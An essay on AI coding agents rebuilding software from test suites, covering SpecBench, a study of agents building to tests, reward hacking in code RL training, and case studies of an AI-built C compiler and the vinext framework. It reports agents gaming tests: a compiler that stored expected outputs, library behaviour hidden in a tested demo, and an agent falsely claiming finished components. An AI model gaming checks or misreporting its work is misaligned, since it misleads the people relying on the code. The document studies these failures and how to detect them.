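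Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a pass rate about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. Letting agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap.

The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, though ($R^2 = 0.21$).

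The largest programs may have the largest gaps because their visible tests check less of their behavior, so size itself may not be the cause either. The nine smallest tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, and the eight largest average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests. The small programs therefore have roughly ten visible tests per thousand lines, and the large ones have roughly one.

### Gaming the tests or failing to generalise

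Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, which means raising a measured score by exploiting its flaws instead of doing what it was meant to measure. They reason that a genuine solution would pass both suites, so any gap must come from gaming the visible one. This doesn't follow, because an agent could try to satisfy the whole specification and manage only the easier part, and single features are easier than combinations.

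The results for weaker models fit that explanation well. These models scored almost as high as stronger models on the visible tests but much lower on the held-out ones. It is simpler to suppose that they could write each feature but couldn't design a program in which the features share information. If the gap measured an inclination to cheat, weaker models would have to be more inclined to cheat than stronger ones.

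When the researchers inspected representative programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The clearest was a C "compiler" that had stored the expected results for the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. The agent's search procedure was partly responsible. It selected programs only by their scores on the visible tests, so it discarded an earlier version from the same run that was a real compiler and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

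A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built for another project also had a gap, of 14.5 points. Claude had worked under human supervision and without SpecBench's visible tests, so it could not have gamed them. The gap arose almost entirely because the compiler accepted invalid programs, which is a missing requirement rather than a failure to combine features. The visible suite for this task tests ordinary language features, so the held-out suite evidently checks a kind of behaviour that the visible one leaves out.

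Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Run the same agents without the visible tests. If their held-out scores rise, the tests were drawing them away from better programs that they could have written. If the scores stay the same or fall, the tests did not cause the failures.
- Try new inputs for each feature on its own. Code that stores or special-cases the tested inputs will fail, while a program with working but disconnected features will mostly pass.
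- Remove the shortcut and see what the agent does next. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends reporting whether the behaviour persists after this, along with how much of the tests the agent could inspect and how many independent runs there were.

In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues added combination tests to the visible suite. The gap for one database task fell from 35 points to nine, so the agent could write a better program and had lacked feedback. The gap rose by 25 points for the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks, which suggests that those combinations were too hard. An agent aiming only for a high visible score might also have built a better database to pass the extra tests, so we can't infer the agent's motive from this experiment.

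### A library that the tests never reached

The first experiment on that list needs a group of agents that work without the tests. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) included such a group in *Building to the Test*. They asked two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table for web pages. The original used the web framework React. The new one had to use Angular and be a reusable library that other programmers could build into their own applications.

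The researchers had 222 tests that compared the new table with the original. Agents with access could run the tests and see the name and result of each, but not its code. A web component does nothing until a page displays it, so the tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library. In one version of the instructions, the researchers told the agents to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal. In another, they left this out and loosened some of the other guidance.

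Besides the scores, the researchers checked four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They ran each combination of model and instructions three times, so each row of the table covers 12 parts.

| Condition | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Library parts unused or missing, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 |
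| No access to tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| Tests, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| Tests, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 6 |
| Tests, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 4 |
| Tests, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 10 |

The agent that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. The other 11 runs with access scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the demo contained some of the behaviour that belonged in the library. Across those seven runs, the library lacked eight of the parts and contained another 12 that the demo never used.

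Unused library code is hard to notice because the library exists and every test passes. To detect it, Ma and colleagues replaced the relevant library functions with empty ones and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the library's resizing code could not have produced the results. In a Claude run with the same perfect score, emptying the equivalent functions made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

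In mutation testing, a mutant that survives normally suggests that the tests are weak. Here, the Claude run had shown that the tests could detect missing resizing code, so survival in the GPT-5.5 run pointed to unused code instead. Without such a comparison, a surviving mutant could mean either weak tests or unused code.

The tests checked the wrong interface, because they examined the demo, while future users would import the library without it. The six runs without tests produced no demo, so the researchers wrote a small application around each library to score it. Doing the same for the other runs would have exposed the eight missing parts and shown whether the 12 unused ones worked.

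The same agents built real libraries in all six runs without the tests, so inability can't explain the missing parts. Access to the tests changed what they built. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". But another agent reported that it had finished a set of table components when it had written only a single 1,758-line file with no library. Ma and colleagues consider lack of integrity and lack of competence as explanations, but the evidence doesn't show which is right.

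The tests also helped a lot. Without them, 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours were missing or wrong, while the three Claude runs that had both the tests and the warning produced real libraries with perfect scores. A drawback is that Claude wrote no unit tests of its own when it had access to the tests, compared with 10 or 11 files of them in each run without access. These results come from 18 runs of one task, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

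### Test suites as training reward

In all of these experiments, the tests affected a single program, but tests can also affect the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earns a reward more likely. For coding tasks, the model is usually rewarded when its program passes the test suite, so a weak suite rewards wrong programs along with correct ones.

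In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 17,861 training tasks whose tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the fixed one, the usual standard for such data. On 5,351 of them, or 30%, an AI agent could write a plausible but wrong fix that still earned the full reward. The researchers strengthened most of these test suites to reject the wrong fixes. To avoid making the tests too strict, they required that the reference fix still pass and that every new check follow from the bug report or from established public behaviour.

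They then trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. After 200 training steps with the strengthened tests, the model solved 59.1% of the problems in a held-out benchmark. With the original tests, it reached at most 55.5% in 350 steps.

During training, the original, weaker tests made the model look better. By step 250, the model trained with the original tests had "mastered" 40.9% of the tasks, meaning that all eight of its attempts at a task passed, compared with 29.0% for the model trained with the stronger tests. The tasks were identical, so Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong programs that the original tests let through. Anyone who compared only the training scores would have picked the worse model. Most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* use one training run per condition, so the size of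 the benefit from stronger tests is uncertain.

The effect of weak tests may also depend on the tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an experiment on short Python problems in which weak tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 points. Few wrong programs may have passed those tests.

The 30% in *Arctic-SWE* is the share of tasks on which a wrong fix *could* pass the tests. Rajan estimated the share of passing fixes that are actually wrong, using a public set of training examples whose creators had kept only those where the agent's fix passed the tests. Of 873 fixes, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct one on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewed those differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 fixes wrong and most of the other differences harmless. No person checked these judgements, and two other model reviews put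 the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%.

Training could also teach models a more general habit of satisfying whatever scores their work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In some of the coding tasks, one of the visible unit tests had a wrong expected output, and the model was free to submit nothing. A model that passed every test had therefore written code to match the mistake. Across all eight kinds of task, specification gaming was 32% to 170% more frequent after the training, with the largest increases in coding.

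Weak tests are only one possible reason for that increase. Some of the untrained models struggled to complete the tasks, so they had less opportunity to exploit them. The researchers also did not compare training on weak tests with training on strong ones.

### Four checks on finished code

A team that receives finished code can look for these problems with four checks. It makes sense to run held-out tests first because they take little effort, and to leave reading the code until last because it takes the most time.

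**Held-out combinations.** The visible examples for `split` cover unequal weights, in `split(100, [1, 3])`, and a leftover cent, in `split(100, [1, 1, 1])`, only separately. The held-out test `split(101, [2, 3, 3])` combines them. Program B fails this test because it gives every leftover cent to the first person in the list.

Models can write such tests too. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that lists the requirements stated in a task and writes new tests for programs that have already passed the original suite. A reviewing agent then judges each test by the task's wording alone. This review matters because generated tests are often wrong. When Rajan had a model write tests to catch known faulty fixes, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix.

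Even with precautions, the results depend heavily on what counts as an error. According to Rajan, *TestJack* rejected 43.5% of the passing programs on the DeepSWE benchmark. Rajan's audit of 1,344 passing programs on the same benchmark confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong, although 542 of the 1,344 (about 40%) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement. The two audits used different programs, but much of the gap probably comes from which differences each audit counted as errors. Clear rules, such as "less than one cent from the exact share", help because they leave little room for disagreement.

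**Generated inputs.** Suppose three people have equal weights. Program B obeys the one-cent rule if the total leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by three. If the remainder is 2, the first person gets both leftover cents, which is 1⅓ cents more than the exact share. B therefore breaks the rule on a third of totals. A test with ten random totals would miss the fault with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%.

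With $k$ equal weights, where $k$ is at least 2, B obeys the rule only if there are fewer than two leftover cents. The chance of missing the fault is then $(2/k)^{10}$:

| People with equal weights | Totals on which B breaks the rule | Chance that ten random totals miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 100% |
| 3 | one in three | 1.7% |
| 4 | one in two | 0.1% |
| 6 | two in three | 0.002% |

Splitting a total between two people never leaves more than one cent over, even with unequal weights, so a generator that produced only pairs could run forever without catching B. Adding a third person helps far more than testing more totals.

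**Disabling parts.** Suppose the team had kept T5, and an agent had satisfied it with a version of B that calls `_rank_remainders` but ignores its result. If someone replaces the helper with an empty function, this version of B still returns the same amounts, whereas program A crashes on any non-empty list. The check shows that B doesn't use the ranking, which matters if, say, a payslip page relies on the helper to explain who got the odd cents. It can't show whether the parts a program does use are correct.

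Reading the code can catch faults that random inputs are likely to miss. For example, a version of `split` might have a line that overpays the first person only when the total is exactly 427 cents. If a generator draws totals evenly from 0 to 1,000, 100 draws will miss this fault about nine times out of ten, but a person reading the function would see the line immediately.

Few people will read all of a 50,000-line program with the same care. Reviewers can start with lines that no test runs, code that can be disabled without making a test fail, and any special treatment of values that appear in the visible tests. A model can help find suspicious code, but reviewers need to check its verdict by running the program. In Rajan's experiments, a model judged whether new tests would catch particular faulty fixes. It was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it answered yes and running the test could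 settle the question.

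## Programs rebuilt by AI from existing test suites

In early 2026, several teams had AI agents rebuild well-known software that already had large test suites. These projects are natural experiments on how well a test suite specifies a program, because outsiders could try the copies on inputs that the tests had missed. But they lack the control groups of an experiment like *Building to the Test*, so interpreting their results requires knowing what the agents had to work from besides the tests.

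### A C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in two weeks, for just under $20,000. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked for a compiler that was compatible with GCC, a widely used open-source C compiler, and could compile the Linux kernel. Carlini specified a few design points and left the details to the agents, which had no internet access.

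Most of the guidance came through tests. According to Anthropic's project description page, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, a human wrote test cases for Claude to pass but never helped it debug. Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build real open-source programs, and added tests after noticing recurring mistakes. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini set up stricter automatic checks on each change.

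The Linux kernel needed a different method because compiling it is a single large task, so all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini used GCC as a reference implementation. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This split one large test into many smaller ones, so different agents could work on different bugs.

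The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. It can build a version of Linux that boots on three processor families, though for one of them it relies on GCC for an early boot stage. It also compiled the PostgreSQL database, which then passed all 237 of its regression tests.

In *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, the developer shbhmrzd wrote small programs to test features such as function pointers, macros and floating-point arithmetic. Claude's compiler produced less efficient machine code than GCC, but the programs' results were correct and matched GCC's.

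Claude's compiler did much worse on random valid C programs generated by two tools, Csmith and YARPGen. YARPGen also works out what each program should print. Csmith doesn't, so testers compile each of its programs in two ways and compare the results. An early report on the project's issue page found that the compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, meaning that it reported no error but the compiled programs behaved wrongly.

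Regehr (2026), whose research group created both tools, then ran YARPGen on the compiler in a loop. Regehr cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug and add a test for it. Codex made 11 repairs, after which Regehr left each tool running overnight:

| Tool | Miscompiled in the early report | Miscompiled after 11 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| YARPGen | 5 of 101 | none of about 200,000 |
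| Csmith | 14 of 101 | none of about 200,000 |

The first column suggests that the test suites don't fully specify C. A compiler could pass nearly all of them and build a working database, yet get one in seven Csmith programs wrong. The rules it broke were basic. In several of the 11 bugs, the compiler mixed up signed and unsigned numbers. One of Regehr's reduced programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. The larger number fits in C's unsigned 32-bit type, which goes up to about 4.3 billion, but not in the signed type, which goes up to only about half that. Regehr compares the bugs to the mistakes of someone who hadn't read the C standard closely, and doesn't recall ever finding one like them in GCC.

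It is not unusual for a compiler to fail random tests. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), who introduced Csmith, found that every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others. A random program may also combine many operations, so a few bugs can make a large share of programs fail.

The second column is evidence against the opposite view, that the agents had merely fitted the compiler to its tests, because the compiler needed only 11 repairs to its 100,000 lines. No short list of repairs could have fixed the "compiler" in *SpecBench* that stored its expected results, which passed none of the held-out tests. Regehr thought the agents' compiler could easily have turned out similarly, too specialised for its test environment ever to compile C in general.

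The Csmith result is especially informative because all 11 bugs came from YARPGen. Csmith therefore worked as a held-out test of the repairs. If the repaired compiler still miscompiled one Csmith program in 67,000, a run of 200,000 independent programs would have had about a 95% chance of catching it. (Regehr doesn't report running Csmith before the repairs, so some of the improvement since the early report may have another cause.)

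Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, argued in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that several design choices looked optimised for passing tests, and predicted that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite. Regehr's results contradict a strong version of that prediction, but only for the part of C that the two tools generate. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes a fault outside that part. The compiler accepts `_Atomic`, which marks a variable that several threads can safely change at once, but ignores its meaning. Testing with valid programs also can't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones, a weakness that *SpecBench* found in a Claude-built C compiler.

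Codex went badly wrong once because of a bad test. One of the shortened programs contained undefined behaviour, for which the C standard allows any result. The test was over-strict because it required a particular result for an input outside the precondition, so Codex tried to fix compiler behaviour that was already correct. Regehr noticed and discarded the change.

### A web framework

Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, and sells hosting for sites built with it. In February 2026 Cloudflare, a rival hosting company, released vinext, a replacement that is easier to run on other companies' servers. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that one engineer directed the work, an AI model wrote almost every line, and using the model cost about $1,100.

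The AI had a lot of help besides the tests. Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude and regularly corrected its course afterwards. Vite, an existing build tool, handled many of the difficult parts. Next.js has thorough documentation, and Faulkner says its interface is "all over the training data". The model also sometimes read the Next.js source code to track down a bug. Faulkner thinks the project would have gone much worse without any one of the documentation, the Next.js tests, Vite or a recent model.

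For each task, the AI wrote code and tests and ran the suite. If the code passed, it went into the project; otherwise it went back for repair. At launch, vinext had over 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) describes all of them as ported from Next.js, but Faulkner says only that the suite included ported tests. The AI wrote others alongside the code, so those tests may share the code's mistakes.

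Faulkner said vinext covered 94% of the Next.js interface. A critic on the Next.js side, who posts as feedthejim, replied that this figure came from a 52-item checklist that counted partial support. On the 13,708 cases in Next.js's own suite, feedthejim reported, vinext passed between 10% and 20%, depending on how it ran. That figure comes from a competitor and is probably too harsh, because some of those tests concern Next.js's own build tool or Vercel's hosting. But it does show that a pass rate means little unless readers know which tests it covers. For a feature called parallel routes, vinext had 15 test cases to Next.js's 90. All 15 covered server-rendered pages, but feedthejim says the hard part is what happens in the browser as people move between pages.

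Vercel lists hosting adapters, which let Next.js run on other companies' platforms, as "verified" only if they are open source and pass every test in the suite (Next.js, 2026).

Security problems surfaced within days. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced that Vercel had found seven vulnerabilities in vinext, two of them critical. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) describes an automated overnight search that returned 45 findings, 24 of which a person confirmed.

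All of these critics had something to gain. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, while Hacktron and Sanglé-Ferrière's company, cubic, sell tools for checking code. The counts also overlap, and Hacktron's 24 include some minor problems and several with the same cause. But the flaws were real, since Cloudflare fixed the ones Hacktron reported. Cloudflare had said at launch that vinext was experimental, although Gergely points out in *The Pulse* that this warning came more than 1,000 words after a boast about customers "running it in production". The one customer named was running it on a beta site.

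### Rules about what must never happen

A functional test checks that a program does something it should, for example that a payee who logs in can see their payslip. A security rule forbids something on every input, including inputs that no honest user would send. For example, a payee must never see another payee's amount, whatever the requests or their order. A page could break this rule and still pass a thousand tests in which one payee opens one payslip, because none of them tries to view another payee's amount.

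Three of the flaws in vinext got past the tests for different reasons:

| What must never happen | Why the tests missed it |
|---|---|
| One user's data reaches another user | The tests sent one request at a time |
| A reply meant for one logged-in user goes into a store that serves everyone | Next.js's protection was in neither its documentation nor its tests |
| A login check disappears without an error | Next.js had a test for this, but nobody ported it |

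The first flaw appeared only when two users were active at once, because vinext kept details of the current request where other requests could overwrite them. A test for this could send overlapping requests from two users and check that each user gets the same reply as when alone. This is a metamorphic relation, like the rule that doubling every weight in `split` doesn't change the result, so nobody has to write out the expected page.

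The second involved a cache. Next.js doesn't share a stored reply if the request carried login details. According to Hacktron, this rule grew out of incidents on live websites, and no test covers it. A developer who rebuilds the cache from the documentation alone will leave it out. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches people to find security flaws, calls such protections "scars" because old software often contains strange-looking checks that someone added after an attack. It advises anyone rebuilding a mature program to read about the original's past vulnerabilities and write a test for each.

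The third shows that functional suites can include prohibitions. Websites often check logins in middleware, which is code that runs before the server sends a page. In finished sites, vinext failed to recognise one of the permitted names for this code. It should have stopped with an error, but it skipped the check and let every request through. Next.js has tests that require the error. *Systematic audit of Next.js test suite (file-by-file)*, an entry by southpolesteve in vinext's list of known issues, explains that the team missed them because it had listed vinext's features and then looked for Next.js tests of each one. Middleware already had some tests, so nobody opened the directory that held the ones requiring the error. The entry proposes going through the Next.js suite one directory at a time, starting with tests of error handling. One part of the suite has more than 365 directories.

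Porting the whole suite still wouldn't have made vinext secure, because Next.js itself had undiscovered flaws. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (May 2026) lists 12 newly disclosed problems. Three let requests bypass the middleware, the same kind of failure that critics had found in vinext. Cloudflare reports that none of the 12 affected vinext, because it is built differently and lacks the vulnerable parts.

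The first version of vinext took a week, but a dependable one took much longer. The first beta came about 20 weeks after the launch, according to *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1*. Version 1.0, which Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) calls production-ready, followed on 28 September, about seven months after the announcement.

### A library with no code

In *All You Need is Specs?* (2026), the software developer Drew Breunig introduces whenwords, a library of five functions that convert between computer timestamps and phrases such as "3 hours ago". Users get a written specification of about 500 lines, 125 tests that pair inputs with outputs, and a short prompt for a coding agent, but no program. The prompt tells the agent to read the specification, write the functions in the user's chosen language and keep going until every test passes.

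Claude Opus 4.5 managed this on the first attempt in every language Breunig tried, including Ruby, Rust and Bash. Willison (2026), in *A Software Library with No Code*, was astonished by how far agents can get with good tests that aren't tied to one programming language.

Nobody has published a systematic check of the resulting programs, but readers have checked the specification. *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (Breunig, 2026) describes a contribution by Mathias Lafeldt, who noticed that the text required rounding up in several situations where three tests required rounding down. An agent that had to pass every test therefore had to break the written rule, as it would if the suite for `split` required `[35, 33, 33]` despite the one-cent rule.

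Breunig never expected the approach to suit all software. A change to the specification might fix the Elixir version and break the Ruby one, and different agents might interpret it differently. Checking one change with four agents in 20 languages would take 80 builds. Bugs would also be hard to track down, since each customer would have a different program. The library whenwords is also tiny. Breunig would not trust a database built this way, and points out that the database SQLite has 51,445 tests.

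Two months later, *Learnings from a No-Code Library* (Breunig, 2026) revised the idea behind the project. Breunig had pictured a one-way process from specification and tests to code. But writing the code raises questions that neither answers, and the answers belong in the specification. Breunig saw this in a project to rebuild the programming language Python, where contributors had long discussions about the right way to implement particular features even though the standard of correctness was very clear.

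Someone also has to notice when an agent answers such a question on its own. An agent writing `split` from the original five tests has to decide how to share two leftover cents, and it may not mention its decision. Breunig's experimental tool Plumb tries to catch these decisions. Whenever a programmer saves changes to the project's history, Plumb reads the changes and the agent's conversations, lists the decisions it finds, and blocks the save until the programmer has reviewed them. It then adds the approved decisions to the specification and reports which requirements have no test. For `split`, the list of decisions might include "the first person gets every leftover cent", which a payer could reject before anyone was overpaid.

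Plumb uses language models to find the decisions, so it can miss some. Breunig hasn't tried it on a large project. Breunig now calls libraries without code "toys" because nobody has proved that they work in practice.

### Whether the tests are enough

Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, concluded from projects like these that a comprehensive test suite is enough to build a new version of any open-source library. If so, a company that publishes its tests gives competitors the means to copy its product. Willison's example was a proposal by the makers of the drawing library tldraw to move their tests to a private repository, apparently in response to vinext.

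The proposal turned out to be a joke. Its author explained that separating the tests from the code would slow down tldraw's own development, and that the company's value came from making good new decisions about the product. Some other projects do keep tests private. SQLite's code is free for anyone to use, but its most thorough test suite, TH3, is a paid product.

Whether Willison is right depends on what "comprehensive" means. If a comprehensive suite specifies all the behaviour anyone cares about, the claim is close to true by definition, but few real suites would qualify. If the word just means large and careful, vinext is a counterexample, because even the full Next.js suite left out the rule about shared replies.

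None of these projects relied on tests alone, either. The models had almost certainly seen the originals, or programs like them, during training. Carlini calls the compiler a "clean-room" implementation, a term for software written without access to the original code. The term is accurate for the two weeks of work, because the agents were offline. Breunig calls it absurd for a model that has learned from all of GitHub. Lattner thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang, into another programming language. Even whenwords has many predecessors, since most programming languages already have a library that turns timestamps into phrases.

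Regehr's result is limited because, although the compiler came close to correct on programs unlike its tests, its general rules may have come from what Claude already knew about C rather than from its tests. Regehr points out that the repairs have the same problem, because Codex had also seen many C compilers.

Carlini's experience giving the same task to earlier Claude 4 models also suggests that the suite was only part of the explanation. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 wrote one that could. The tests and other support probably improved over the same period, so the models may not account for all of the difference. But much of it must have come from them, including the difference in how well the code worked beyond the test suites.

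A model may know a rule and still fail to apply it until a test fails. The compiler broke C's rules for signed and unsigned numbers, which are standard textbook material. Vinext lacked the protection for shared replies, even though the code for it was public in Next.js.

One of the worst flaws in vinext may have come from a gap in the model's knowledge. The name that vinext failed to recognise was new in Next.js 16, which came out after most models' training had ended. The model could read the current Next.js code and sometimes did, so Sanglé-Ferrière goes too far in concluding that the AI "literally couldn't have known about it".

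A cleaner experiment would change the rules of a familiar program. Researchers could invent a version of C in which, for example, division rounds differently, update the test suite's expected results to match, and ask an agent to build a compiler from the suite. On inputs outside the suite, the agent's compiler would either follow the altered rule, which the agent could only have learned from the tests, or revert to ordinary C. Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on single functions, using pairs of rules, and Qwen3.8-27B often missed the less natural rule even when given examples.

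Many companies have private rules that, like that invented language, no model has seen. Suppose a contract gives leftover cents to the people with the largest weights, as program D does. T1 to T4 are consistent with both that contract and program A, so an agent that relies on common practice to fill the gap the tests leave could easily write A.
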